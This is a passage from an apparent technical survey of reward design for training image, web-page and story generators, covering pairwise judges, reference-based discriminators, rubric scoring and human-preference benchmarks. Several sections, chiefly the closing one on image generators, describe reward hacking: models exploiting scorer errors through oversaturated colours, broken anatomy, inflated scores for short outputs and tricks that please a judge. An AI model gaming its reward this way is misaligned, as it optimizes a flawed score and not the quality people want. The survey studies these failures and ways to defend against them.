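The evidence that the paintings improved is weaker than it looks from these numbers. A score of 0.65 means different things under the two rewards, so reaching it sooner doesn't show that the model learned faster. Several things also changed at once: the comparisons were new, HPSv3's weight tripled and the sliding scale for length was removed. Removing that scale might by itself explain some of the shorter code.

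This is a single self-reported project, with no blind test of whether other people prefer the new paintings. *how to navigate*, a slide deck from the project, labels its examples "best picks". Hugging Face's *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv* (2026), a post about the same task, notes that the project's account covers only an early stage with close-up flowers and that the project had not yet released open artifacts. The diagnosis of the first reward follows from the weights and correlations, so it is more convincing than the claimed advantage of the second.

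The hand ratings also had limited influence, because they determined only which paintings a rollout had to beat, while the judge model determined what counted as better. If the judge rates strong colours higher and Narreddi loves pale ones, a garish flower could beat a painting Narreddi loves and earn the full reward. The team planned to train a small reward model on the ratings next, but did not get to it. The ratings would then also have determined what counted as better.

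A narrow pool causes further problems. All 1,664 candidates were generated images, so the pool couldn't include a style that the generators never produced. A pool of hibiscus close-ups is a poor standard for judging a landscape. Once the model beats nearly every reference, the comparisons no longer distinguish good paintings from better ones, and someone has to find stronger references.

### Why a judge may compare better than it scores

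The original judges scored each painting from 0 to 10, and the scores clustered near 0. Asking a judge to use this scale does not define what a 6 looks like. If a judge gives every amateurish watercolour a whole number from 0 to 2, it has only three scores to choose from, and paintings of different quality will often tie.

Neither a model nor a human annotator needs a scale to compare two paintings. If the judge is equally harsh on both, the harshness cancels out, but errors that affect only one painting, such as a preference for bright colours, remain.

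Comparisons introduce their own errors. As with AesRM, the order of the candidates can change the result, and checking both orders requires twice as many comparisons. The random choice of opponents also adds noise. With two opponents per rollout, a painting that would beat half of the pool has a one-in-four chance of winning both comparisons and the same chance of losing both. Using more opponents, or giving every rollout in a group the same ones, would reduce this noise.

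A reference pool keeps the number of comparisons manageable. For a group of 16 rollouts, scoring each one separately takes 16 judgments, comparing every pair takes 120, and comparing each rollout with two references takes 32. The pool also makes progress visible, because win rates against a fixed pool can rise as the paintings improve, while win rates within a group always average one half (counting a tie as half a win).

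Xu and colleagues preferred pointwise training for Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, but they were training a scorer on human labels. The scorer learned from annotators' ratings which pictures deserve a 3 and which a 4. A general model that receives only a prompt hasn't been trained on those ratings.

Even trained scorers can be more accurate when they compare two images than when they score one alone. *ReinDriveGen* (2026) tested two scorers for generated driving scenes, both built on the same frozen image network. The one that compared two vehicle images predicted the preferred image 95% of the time, against 91% for the one that scored each image separately. *Think Before You Score* (2026) uses pairs to help train a scorer, then scores images one at a time during reinforcement learning to save computation. A few hundred verdicts are usually too few to train a scorer with a reliable scale, so prompted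 comparisons are a sensible first choice for a developer who has only that many.

### Reference images that define the reward

Reference images can also define the reward. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a discriminator to distinguish reference images from generated ones, then uses its score as the reward. SPIRAL trained its painting policy in much the same way. The developer only has to choose the references, and nobody has to rate or compare the generator's output.

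For a discriminator R that gives each image a score between 0 and 1, the loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{ref}}[\log R(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{gen}}[\log(1 - R(x))].$$

The best possible discriminator gives an image the score

$$R^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)},$$

where the two probabilities describe how common the image is among the references and among the generator's output. Suppose linocuts make up 40% of the reference posters but only 10% of the generated ones. A linocut then scores 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, and training makes linocuts more common. As their share of the output approaches 40%, their score falls towards 0.5. This makes the reward harder to exploit than a frozen scorer, because a trick that becomes common in the output, but not among the references, loses its value when the discriminator next learns.

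The researchers tried two versions on Stable Diffusion 3. One starts with PickScore and updates it only when generated images score higher on average than the references, which they treat as a warning of reward hacking. The other uses DINOv2, a network that learned visual features from unlabelled images. DINOv2 stays frozen, and a small classifier on top scores both the whole image and random patches, so the reward covers composition as well as texture.

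Twelve expert evaluators compared images for 100 prompts per reward setting. On image quality, they preferred the first version to a model trained on PickScore with ordinary Flow-GRPO 70.0% of the time, although both models had almost the same PickScore (22.78 and 22.82). On aesthetics, they preferred the DINOv2 version to the original generator 72.4% of the time. The DINOv2 version also won more than 70% of comparisons with a supervised fine-tuned model on both aesthetics and quality, which suggests that the adversarial reward did more than imitation alone.

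Two hundred references seemed to be enough. The DINO similarity between generated and reference images rose from 0.592 to 0.621 with 200 references and to 0.619 with 1,000. A small set can therefore make the generator's images more like the references. Whether people like the results equally well is unknown, because the human test used the main set-up, which had eight references per prompt. Another generator, Qwen-Image, made those references, so the method partly transferred Qwen-Image's look to an older model.

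If the reference set is narrow, the discriminator gives low scores to good work that differs from it. In the poster example, even an excellent photo collage would score 0 if the references contained no collages. This helps when a developer wants a narrow style. Mao and colleagues used one set of anime images and one of science-fiction images to move the generator towards those styles, though they demonstrate this with sample pictures rather than measurements.

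### Edits and captions

Writers can supply more information by correcting a text than by rating it. If an editor improves a generated paragraph, the original and the edited version form a preference pair in which the edited version is preferred. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) uses such edits to build rewards for writing. An editor who saves two successive revisions produces three pairs, because each revision should be preferred to every earlier version.

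These pairs are unusually informative because the two versions share a subject and most of their words. A reader who prefers a story about a shipwreck to one about an office may be responding to the subject, whereas an edit that removes a cliché changes little else. A reward model can therefore learn what matters from fewer examples, but editing takes more time and skill than choosing.

If the edits come from one person, the reward can learn that person's habits instead of general quality. An editor who almost always shortens paragraphs would train it to score shorter paragraphs higher. Since the winner of each pair has had more human editing than the loser, the reward might also learn to detect signs of editing. And because edits stay close to the draft, they provide little evidence about how good a completely different way of telling the story would be.

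Experiments with jokes test more directly how much a model can learn from a small dataset. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the *New Yorker*'s weekly contest, in which readers submit captions for a cartoon and rate each other's as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny. They used 279 contests for training and 100 for testing. From each training cartoon, they made ten easy pairs (a caption ranked 1–10 against one ranked 1000–1009) and ten harder pairs (30–39 against 300–309), for a total of 5,580 pairs.

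They then fine-tuned GPT-4o to choose the caption that readers had ranked higher. It received a description of the cartoon, the two captions and explanations of the jokes from another model, o1-preview. Five experts on the contest, including its creator Bob Mankoff, judged pairs from 50 of the test cartoons:

| | Easy pairs | Harder pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with prompting only | 71.3% | 56.2% |
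| Fine-tuned, without explanations | 79.4% | 59.7% |
| Fine-tuned, with explanations | 84.7% | 63.0% |
| Average expert | 78.0% | 61.6% |
| Majority of experts | 84.0% | 66.0% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68.0% |

Better inputs explain part of the result. About 23.5% of the machine-written cartoon descriptions contained errors, and correcting them raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy on easy pairs from 81.3% to 84.7%. Describing the audience in the prompt helped much less than these corrections, and far less than examples of this audience's taste. The researchers tried eleven personas, including *New Yorker* readers, a judge and a computer-science PhD, and the model made similar choices even when the personas were very different.

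However, the dataset's 279 cartoons represent much more human effort than 279 judgments from one artist, because each ranking combines the votes of many readers. The pairs also have reliable winners, whereas one person's choices between similar works may change from day to day.

Zhou and colleagues suggest using the model as a reward for caption writing but do not test this. During training, the model would compare captions from a single policy, which probably differ less than captions ranked 1 and 1000. The 63.0% accuracy on harder pairs is therefore more relevant than the headline 84.7%, and even the harder pairs may be easier than pairs from a policy. The training data also come from one magazine's audience, so the model could reward dry remarks about office life even when the intended readers prefer puns.

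### Page designs that a program can check

For web pages, slides and other designs written as code, automatic checks can replace some human judgments, so that limited human or model judgment can be reserved for questions a program can't answer.

In *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained small models called AesCoder to build web pages. The reward had three parts. A syntax check had a weight of 0.1. GPT-5 scored a screenshot for its fit to the request, appearance and structure, with a weight of 0.8. For the final 0.1, a GPT-4o agent tried up to three interactions, such as clicking a button, and counted how many worked.

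The model improved more when the reward involved seeing the page than when a judge only read its code. After supervised training, the four-billion-parameter model scored 78.1 out of 100 for static design. Reinforcement learning raised this to 79.0 with the code-reading judge and 81.9 with the full reward. The number of successful interactions rose from 0.62 to 0.71 with the code-reading judge and 1.04 with the full reward.

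These scores are biased towards the full reward because the agents that supplied it also scored the benchmark. In a more independent test, humans compared models on 100 requests. AesCoder won over 55% of comparisons with two open models of about 30 billion parameters, and close to half of those with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, then leading models.

*AesCode* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a separate project with a similar name, added reference images to this kind of reward. For each request, an image generator first draws an attractive infographic, which often contains incorrect text or numbers. The system then breaks the request and the picture down into a *design graph*, a list of elements with their contents, appearance and relations. It takes the content requirements from the request and design ideas from the picture.

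Six rewards come from programs that check execution, text, page boundaries, tables and charts, the position of text, and white space. The seventh is the share of "yes" answers a vision-language model gives to yes-or-no questions from the graph, such as whether a particular group of cards lines up. As in Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, training normalises each reward separately before combining them. Summing the rewards before normalising them lowered the visual score from 75.8 to 70.7, probably because the easily satisfied code checks outweighed the judgments of appearance.

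The researchers also changed how the reward assessed visual design. All the models below had eight billion parameters and began with the same supervised training, after which the visual score was 65.9:

| Reward for visual design | Visual score after training |
|---|---|
| None, only checks of code and content | 66.6 |
| Text position and white space | 68.1 |
| The same, plus one overall score from a judge | 68.9 |
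| The same, plus a CLIP-based score | 70.5 |
| The same, plus questions written without a graph | 72.6 |
| The same, plus questions from the design graph | 75.8 |

Checking code and content alone barely improved appearance. Asking for a single overall score helped only slightly more, while specific questions produced most of the improvement. This fits Narreddi's experience with absolute scores but points to a different solution. A developer can make a judge's task easier by asking for a comparison or a narrower question.

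The visual scores came from a different set of questions, based only on the request, so the benchmark did not directly reward copying the reference. In a blinded human study, the 32-billion-parameter model's designs were about as attractive as GPT-5.5's and met more of the content requirements (86.5% against 83.5%). Its remaining failures included losing the connections between related elements and turning icons into generic marks.

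During training, though, each request has only one reference picture. The layout check gives points for text placed where it appears in that picture, so a different but equally good arrangement can lose points. A single generator, GPT-Image-2, also produced all the references for reinforcement learning, so its design tendencies can spread through thousands of requests.

AesCoder has no reference pictures, but its judge's instructions can be just as narrow. The judge, GPT-5, has to assess the use of "modern design features" such as lighting, transparency and gradients, so it could mark down a deliberately plain page.

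## Language-model judges and rubrics as rewards for writing

Developers who train models to write stories and poems take most of the reward from other language models, because a program can check whether the text on a slide overlaps but not whether a story's ending works. They use scalar reward models, generative reward models and prompted judges with rubrics.

A *scalar reward model* gives each story a single number, as PickScore does for images. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) built one by adding a linear layer to an eight-billion-parameter language model and training it with the Bradley–Terry loss. The reward model takes little compute to run because it doesn't generate text, but its scores come without an explanation.

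A *generative reward model* outputs its judgment as text. It typically analyses the plots, characters and originality of two stories, then names the better one. Some versions skip the analysis and output only "A" or "B". Like a scalar model, it learns from recorded human choices.

A prompted judge needs no such training. It scores the story on each criterion of a written rubric, so the reward can be changed by editing the rubric. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write long stories this way. They added a criterion against overwrought language after models trained towards the rubric's positive criteria wrote purple prose. With a scalar reward model, they would have had to collect new comparisons. They also argue that a trained reward model can become less reliable as the policy's stories drift away from those it learned from. A prompted judge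 doesn't depend on a fixed set of training comparisons, but it can still misjudge an unusual story.

### From rubric scores to one number

GRPO needs one reward per story, so the developer has to combine the criteria. The usual way is a weighted average,

$$R = \sum_k w_k s_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1,$$

where s_k is the score on criterion k and w_k its weight. Suppose a model writes two murder mysteries. Story A has beautiful sentences, but its murderer dies before the murder. Story B is plainly written, and its plot works.

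| Criterion | Weight | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.4 | 10 | 6 |
| Characters | 0.2 | 7 | 7 |
| Fit to the request | 0.2 | 8 | 8 |
| Plot | 0.2 | 2 | 8 |
| **Reward** | | **7.4** | **7.0** |

The extra four points for style outweigh the six points lost on plot, so the policy would learn to write more stories like A.

With equal weights, B would win by 7.25 to 6.75. B would also win, by 6.9 to 6.5, if the developer kept the original weights but used a geometric mean, because a very low score lowers the total more. A developer can also set the reward to zero when the plot score falls below a minimum. That rules out the trade completely, but if every story in a group fails the minimum, the group provides no training signal for GRPO.

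Rajendhran and colleagues found this problem in EQ-Bench Longform, a story benchmark with 12 criteria. Its standard formula gives five times the normal weight to avoiding forced poetry and metaphor. A model they fine-tuned on human stories scored 1.4 out of 20 for plot and 2.7 for coherence. Its repetitive prose contained almost no metaphors, so it received nearly full marks on the heavily weighted criterion, which supplied roughly two thirds of its total. It scored 41.9 out of 100 overall, while the much more coherent model it started from scored 32.2. With equal weights, the fine-tuned model scored 26.0 and the original scored 42.6.

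For their own training, the researchers used a rubric with 16 main criteria. Six award up to 100 points in total for strengths such as character depth, narrative arc and voice. The other ten subtract up to 151 points for faults such as contradictions, clichés and over-explanation. The judge can also add or subtract up to 8 points for anything these criteria don't cover. Because the deductions can exceed the points for strengths, good prose can't fully make up for many faults.

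Subtracting points for faults favors short stories, which have fewer sentences in which to find faults. The researchers saw short outputs receive inflated scores, so they multiplied the reward of a story that was too short by the square root of the ratio of its length to the target length. A story a quarter as long as requested kept half its reward.

Describing what each score should mean also made judges agree more. Three judge models agreed moderately when the rubric only named its criteria (an intraclass correlation of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement), and adding descriptions raised the correlation to 0.81. A more capable model was sometimes a less consistent judge. In pairwise comparisons between stories whose rubric scores differed by less than 30 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the same winner in both presentation orders only 31% of the time, while the smaller Gemini 3 Flash did so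 52% to 64% of the time.

### How often scorers agree with readers

Judges can agree with each other and still disagree with readers. LitBench tests whether judges agree with readers, using pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories from prompts and readers upvote the ones they like. Both stories in a pair answer the same prompt, and the one with clearly more upvotes counts as better. LitBench has 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

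Fein and colleagues kept only pairs in which the winner was posted after the loser, so that extra time to collect votes couldn't explain the win. Winners were longer in 65% of pairs, so they also removed pairs until winners were shorter as often as longer. These filters improved the scorers more than extra data did. A small reward model trained on a far larger set of pairs levelled off at 65% accuracy without the posting-time filter. Without the length filter, it levelled off at 70% and mostly picked the longer story.

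| Scorer | Agreement with Reddit votes |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 58% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73% |
| Trained generative model, with written reasoning | 72% |
| Trained generative model, verdict only | 78% |
| Trained scalar model | 78% |

Training on the forum's votes let models with seven or eight billion parameters beat the best prompted judge. The prompted judges date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do as well as the trained models.

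The trained scorer's accuracy fell sharply on other kinds of writing. For 40 prompts, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories each, and the scorer picked the best and worst. Human readers preferred its top-rated story to its bottom-rated one only 56.4% of the time, although these two should have been the easiest to tell apart. Some of the shortfall may come from readers disagreeing with one another. The scorer also did little better than guessing, or slightly worse, on four of five test sets from *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, which mostly contain edited machine-written drafts. A policy in training also produces machine-written stories, so these results are more relevant to the scorer's use as a reward than the 78% accuracy.

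Upvotes are also an imperfect measure of quality. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that humour, posting time, social dynamics and an author's reputation can affect them. In the 50 pairs they read, winning stories often had a twist or a clever punchline. In a separate analysis, a simple model using 32 features of the text predicted 61.2% of the votes. Inner thoughts and self-referential storytelling counted in a story's favour, while long explanations of an invented world counted against it. Fein and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that votes reflect the writing, but it doesn't separate good writing from writing that suits this forum, so a reward model trained on the votes may teach a policy to end every story with a twist.

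### Does written reasoning help?

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models and prompted judges on WritingPreferenceBench, which pairs texts of similar correctness and length. Scalar reward models picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time and prompted judges 53.9%, both close to chance. Generative reward models that reason before giving a verdict reached 81.8%. In LitBench, by contrast, reasoning lowered a trained model's accuracy from 78% to 72%.

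The scalar models' results are easier to reconcile. LitBench trained its scalar model on data from the same forum that supplied its test, while general-purpose reward models usually learn from preferences between chatbot answers. A general-purpose model can do well on ordinary comparisons by detecting mistakes or favouring longer answers, and WritingPreferenceBench removes both cues. LitBench also removes the overall advantage of length, but its scalar model had thousands of examples of what the forum's users like.

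The disagreement about reasoning may come from how the models learned to reason. Fein and colleagues trained theirs to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1, which agreed with Reddit voters only 70% of the time as a judge. Imitating explanations doesn't necessarily teach a model to reach the right verdict, whereas reinforcement learning can reward the reasoning that leads to correct verdicts. Reasoning alone is not enough, since LitBench's prompted judges all had to give reasons before choosing.

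Whether reasoning helps may also depend on the kind of preference being predicted. A written analysis of character and plot should help predict a careful reader's choice, but it may miss the joke that made hundreds of people upvote a story. In LitBench, verdicts were more often correct when the explanation discussed the plot, while most other features of the explanations made little difference. This evidence doesn't settle the question. A fair test would train models with and without reasoning on the same pairs, using both imitation and reinforcement learning, and test them on both datasets.

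A model's written reasons may not determine its score, even when reasoning improves accuracy. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) had the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 rate passages out of 10. Its explanations often praised precise vocabulary. Moëll then took famous passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell, weakened them in one respect at a time, and had the model rate each version five times.

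| Change to the passage | Average loss in score |
|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 |
| Less imagery | 0.56 |
| Uniform rhythm | 1.99 |
| Generic voice | 2.34 |
| Simpler sentence structure | 2.78 |
| All of these | 5.64 |

Replacing "spiteful" with "mean" in the opening of Morrison's *Beloved* made little difference, but breaking up complex sentences lowered the score substantially. With a second model, Qwen QwQ, simpler vocabulary lowered the score by almost the same amount (0.40). The effect of a generic voice ranged from 5.7 points for Woolf to 0.4 for Orwell.

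This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the explanations were false. Moëll made the changes by hand, and swapping a few words may be a smaller change than rewriting every sentence. The model also recognised some of the famous texts, which could have kept their scores up. Without ratings from people, it is unclear whether readers would have reacted differently. The test is still useful because a policy learns from the judge's scores, not its comments. A developer who wants vivid word choice should therefore check that removing it lowers the reward.

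### Quality and fixed requirements

Many writing tasks also have requirements that are clearly either met or not. A slogan may have to start with a certain letter, or a story may have to stay under 500 words. A reward for quality can easily fail to reflect whether the text meets these requirements, and a fixed bonus for meeting them may be too small to matter or so large that it outweighs quality.

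Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, set the penalty separately for each group. A scalar model trained on 200,000 human comparisons scores the writing, and a prompted model checks whether each text meets every requirement. The method then subtracts a penalty δ from the texts that fail, large enough to put all of them below the group's average. If k of n texts fail, the new average is (Σr − kδ)/n. For the best failing text, with score r_max, to end up at least γ below this average,

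$$r_{\max} - \delta \le \frac{\sum r - k\delta}{n} - \gamma \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \delta \ge \frac{n\,r_{\max} + n\gamma - \sum r}{n-k}.$$

Suppose three slogans score 7, 8 and 4, and only the one with 8 breaks a rule. With γ = 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4, which lowers the 8 to 4 and the average to 5. Only the slogan with 7 then gets a positive advantage. Lowering the average can also turn a mediocre text that obeys the rules into a positive example. If the scores had been 5.5, 8 and 5.5, the same penalty would have moved both 5.5s from below average to above it.

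When every text in a group fails, no penalty can separate them, so the method discards the group. It also discards groups in which all the scores are very high or very low. The results for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters show how much this filtering contributed:

| Reward | Writing quality (WritingBench) | Instructions followed (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.14 | 83.4% |
| Quality only | 7.05 | 80.4% |
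| Requirements only | 5.73 | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 84.0% |
| RLMR without filtering | 7.34 | 87.1% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 86.7% |

Models trained with RLMR write better than those trained with simple averaging mostly because of the filtering, and they follow instructions better because of the penalty. Training on quality alone also made the texts much longer, averaging over 1,400 tokens, which may explain why they broke more rules.

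Human evaluators compared outputs for 200 requests. They preferred RLMR to the quality-only model 45.5% of the time and to simple averaging 33.5% of the time; the rest were ties and losses. The abstract's "72.75% win rate" matches neither figure, so people seem to have seen an improvement, but probably a smaller one over averaging than the benchmark suggests.

### Learned critics and changing criteria

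*Rewarding Creativity* used a generative reward model to train a model that continues stories from character profiles, the plot so far and an outline. Professional screenwriters compared more than 4,000 pairs of continuations. They gave no reasons for their choices, so the developers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write an analysis and a verdict for each pair in both orders. They kept an analysis only if both verdicts matched the screenwriter's choice. Only about 1,400 pairs passed. On the rest, Gemini, a leading judge in 2025, either disagreed with the screenwriter or changed its verdict when the order was swapped.

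The reward model first learned to imitate these analyses. It was then trained on the rejected pairs by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for matching the screenwriter and −1 otherwise. This training gave 50% more weight to confident mistakes and low-confidence correct answers, and half the normal weight to confident correct answers. The two-stage approach addresses the weakness of pure imitation in LitBench's reasoning model.

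To get more data, the developers added pairs on which several language models agreed regardless of the order in which the pair was shown. These extra pairs contain no human judgments, so they can reinforce tastes that the models share. The reward model agreed with screenwriters 68% of the time. The paper reports that stories from the 72-billion-parameter model trained with this reward model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro's in overall quality. The writing model had already trained on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text, so the result can't be attributed to the reward model alone.

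A fixed set of criteria may suit a long mystery better than a four-line poem. In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore had their reward model write new criteria for each request before comparing the answers. The policy learned from these comparisons without example texts or supervised fine-tuning. They report that it improved across varied writing tasks and learned to plan long pieces but write short ones directly. All answers to one request can share the same criteria, which keeps the comparisons fair. But if the reward model writes poor criteria, such as requiring a clear message in a nonsense poem, all the answers are judged by the wrong standard and the policy learns from those judgments.

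*Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model that served as its own critic. For open-ended requests, including creative writing, it generated several answers and compared them in pairs against rubrics. Some rubrics described general qualities such as clarity, while others banned tricks for pleasing a judge, such as opening with praise for the user or explaining why the answer is good. The developers kept training the critic on tasks with checkable answers, hoping that better judgment there would carry over to subjective tasks. That seems plausible for consistency and attention to instructions, but much less so for taste in poetry. The developers also acknowledge that the rubrics may favour confident answers even to ambiguous questions, which could be a handicap in fiction.

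### A long rubric and a human example

Rajendhran and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, with a prompted Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, using 1,388 stories from published anthologies and prompts written to fit them. The run took about 48 hours on four GPUs and cost just under $500, including about $60 for the judge.

The researchers worried that learning would stall as the policy's stories began to receive similar scores, since GRPO learns only from differences within a group. Their solution was to add a human-written story to each group of five rollouts. Its advantage is

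$$A^* = \alpha\,\frac{r^* - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where r* is the human story's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the five rollouts alone. The factor α rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 training steps.

Suppose the rollouts score 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, and the human story scores 0.65. The best rollout gets an advantage of about 1.6, while the human story gets about 9.5 even after it is multiplied by 0.4. The closer the rollouts' scores are to each other, the more the update pushes the policy to imitate the human story. This gives training a clear direction when the rollouts don't, but it also brings back some of the limits of imitation.

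GPT-5.4 scored the stories with the same rubric, and the original model averaged 18.5. Supervised training on the human stories alone lowered the average to −60.6 and made the model write far more than requested. The model trained with ordinary GRPO averaged 49.7, and the one trained with GRPO and human stories averaged 52.1. On requests for 8,000 to 12,000 words, they scored 37.7 and 44.1, respectively. Most of the improvement came from training on the rubric, and the human stories helped mainly with stories longer than any in the training set.

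The explanation about stalled learning remains untested because both versions, including ordinary GRPO, were still improving when training ended. Each version was trained only once, so the 2.4-point difference could be partly luck.

Two annotators with copyediting or freelance writing experience then rated 60 texts without knowing which model had written them. With ties counted as half a win, they preferred the trained model to the original 67.5% of the time, with a 95% interval of 55% to 80%. They preferred it to a Qwen model three times its size 51.2% of the time. The annotators often disagreed. For example, one gave a wedding speech 5 out of 5 and the other gave it 2, while its automatic score was 95 out of 100.

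They liked the trained model's distinctive voice but complained about contradictory details and heavy, jargon-filled prose. Although the training rubric had a separate penalty for overwrought language, the model's purple-prose score on EQ-Bench Longform fell only from 15.5 to 14.5 out of 20. GPT-5.4 scored 6.8.

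## How image generators exploit aesthetic rewards

Training reinforces high-scoring posters, whether they are better or the scorer has overrated them. How much of a rise in reward reflects better posters therefore depends on how large the scorer's errors are compared with the differences in quality.

### Why optimization finds errors

Let the reward be r = q + e, where q is a poster's true quality and e is an error unrelated to that quality. If both follow normal distributions, the expected quality of a poster with reward r is

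$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid r] = \mu_q + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,(r - \mu_r),$$

where μ_q and μ_r are the average quality and reward, and σ_q and σ_e are the standard deviations of quality and error. If quality and error have equal standard deviations, the fraction is 1/2, so on average half of a high-scoring poster's extra reward is error. If the errors have twice the standard deviation, their variance is four times as large, and four fifths of the extra reward is error.

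Suppose a generator makes ten posters whose quality has a standard deviation of 1, and a developer keeps the one with the highest reward. The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on average, which gives these results:

| Standard deviation of error | Extra reward of the chosen poster | Extra quality | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0 |
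| 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 |

The noisiest scorer makes the posters appear to improve the most, although they actually improve the least. The problem also tends to get worse during training, because as the policy's posters become more alike in quality, scoring errors of the same size account for more of the differences in reward.

Independent errors can't explain everything, though. In this formula, expected quality always rises with the reward, but by a smaller amount. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that quality can eventually fall as the reward keeps rising.

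The researchers worked with language models. Collecting human judgments throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then trained policies on a smaller model's score and tracked the gold model's score. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold model's score rose at first and then fell.

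With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

which peaks at d = e^{α/β − 1}. The value of α was nearly the same for reward models of all sizes, but β was smaller for larger ones, so the decline began later. If α/β is 2, for example, the peak is at d ≈ 2.7, and halving β moves it to about 20. Larger policies gained less from training and exploited the reward model about as much as smaller ones.

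The researchers think the decline happens mainly because the policy moves towards outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. An image scorer could learn the same kind of rule about vivid colour and apply it to pictures more saturated than any it was trained on. The scorer's error then depends on the policy, growing as training adds more colour.

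These curves come from text, and the gold score came from a model, so they leave out any mismatch between that score and what people want. The pattern looks similar in images. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) compares training rewards with separate gold scores for image generators. Pictures from models trained with *DanceGRPO* developed horizontal and vertical stripes. When the reward was for correct lettering, the text spread across the picture until the rest of the scene had almost disappeared. *GRPO-Guard* attributes the rapid decline to a failure of PPO's clipping, which should have limited each update.

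### One generator under four rewards

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, an open model that can both interpret and generate images, on different rewards to compare how each affected its images. They trained it for about 3,000 steps. One run used HPSv2, and another used Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present. A third used ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, and a fourth combined HPSv2 with Grounding DINO.

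Training mostly improved the kind of score used as the reward and made others worse. Training on HPSv2 raised HPSv2 and the aesthetic score but lowered the scores for correct objects and for matching the prompt. Training on the detector or ORM did the opposite. PickScore and UnifiedReward showed no consistent improvement under any reward. In the HPSv2 run, the scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains.

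HPSv2 led to images with striking backgrounds and unrealistic, oversaturated colours, and adding the detector did not remove them. The detector and ORM led to simple scenes with the requested object in the middle, presumably because clutter makes an object harder to recognise and a rich background does not increase the reward. All four rewards produced malformed objects and bodies, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

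None of the rewards was meant to encourage broken structure, so Hong and colleagues tested whether the scorers noticed it. For each of 202 pairs, people had identified one image with artifacts and one without, both for the same prompt. Accuracy counts a tie as half:

| Scorer | Preferred the clean image | Tie | Preferred the flawed image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
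| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

With 202 pairs, guessing would give an accuracy between about 0.43 and 0.57 in 95% of tests. HPSv2 was therefore no better than guessing, and the LAION predictor may slightly favour flawed images. The detector and ORM had low accuracies because they usually gave both images the same score, so they would rarely reward a flaw but would do little to discourage one.

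ArtifactReward, in the last row, is the researchers' remedy. It prompts a general vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a question about whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and the reward is the probability of "no" relative to "yes". An automatic procedure improves the question using about 200 labelled images, while the model's weights stay fixed. The procedure collects the images that the model misjudges with the current question, has a language model suggest better wordings, and keeps the ones that work best. The improved question lists things to look for, such as blending errors and irregular lighting, and excludes deliberately surreal styles. Tuning on examples similar to those in the test helped ArtifactReward reach its accuracy of 0.80.

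The researchers then added ArtifactReward to the other rewards during training. GPT-4o rated the results on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require general knowledge:

| Generator | Reward | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-1B | None (original) | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| | HPSv2 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| | HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | None (original) | 0.55 | 0.55 |
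| | HPSv2 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| | HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Training with HPSv2 made the small generator's pictures more realistic and the large generator's less realistic. This is consistent with a scorer that distinguishes poor pictures from decent ones but is a bad guide to improving pictures that are already decent. Adding ArtifactReward made both generators' pictures more realistic.

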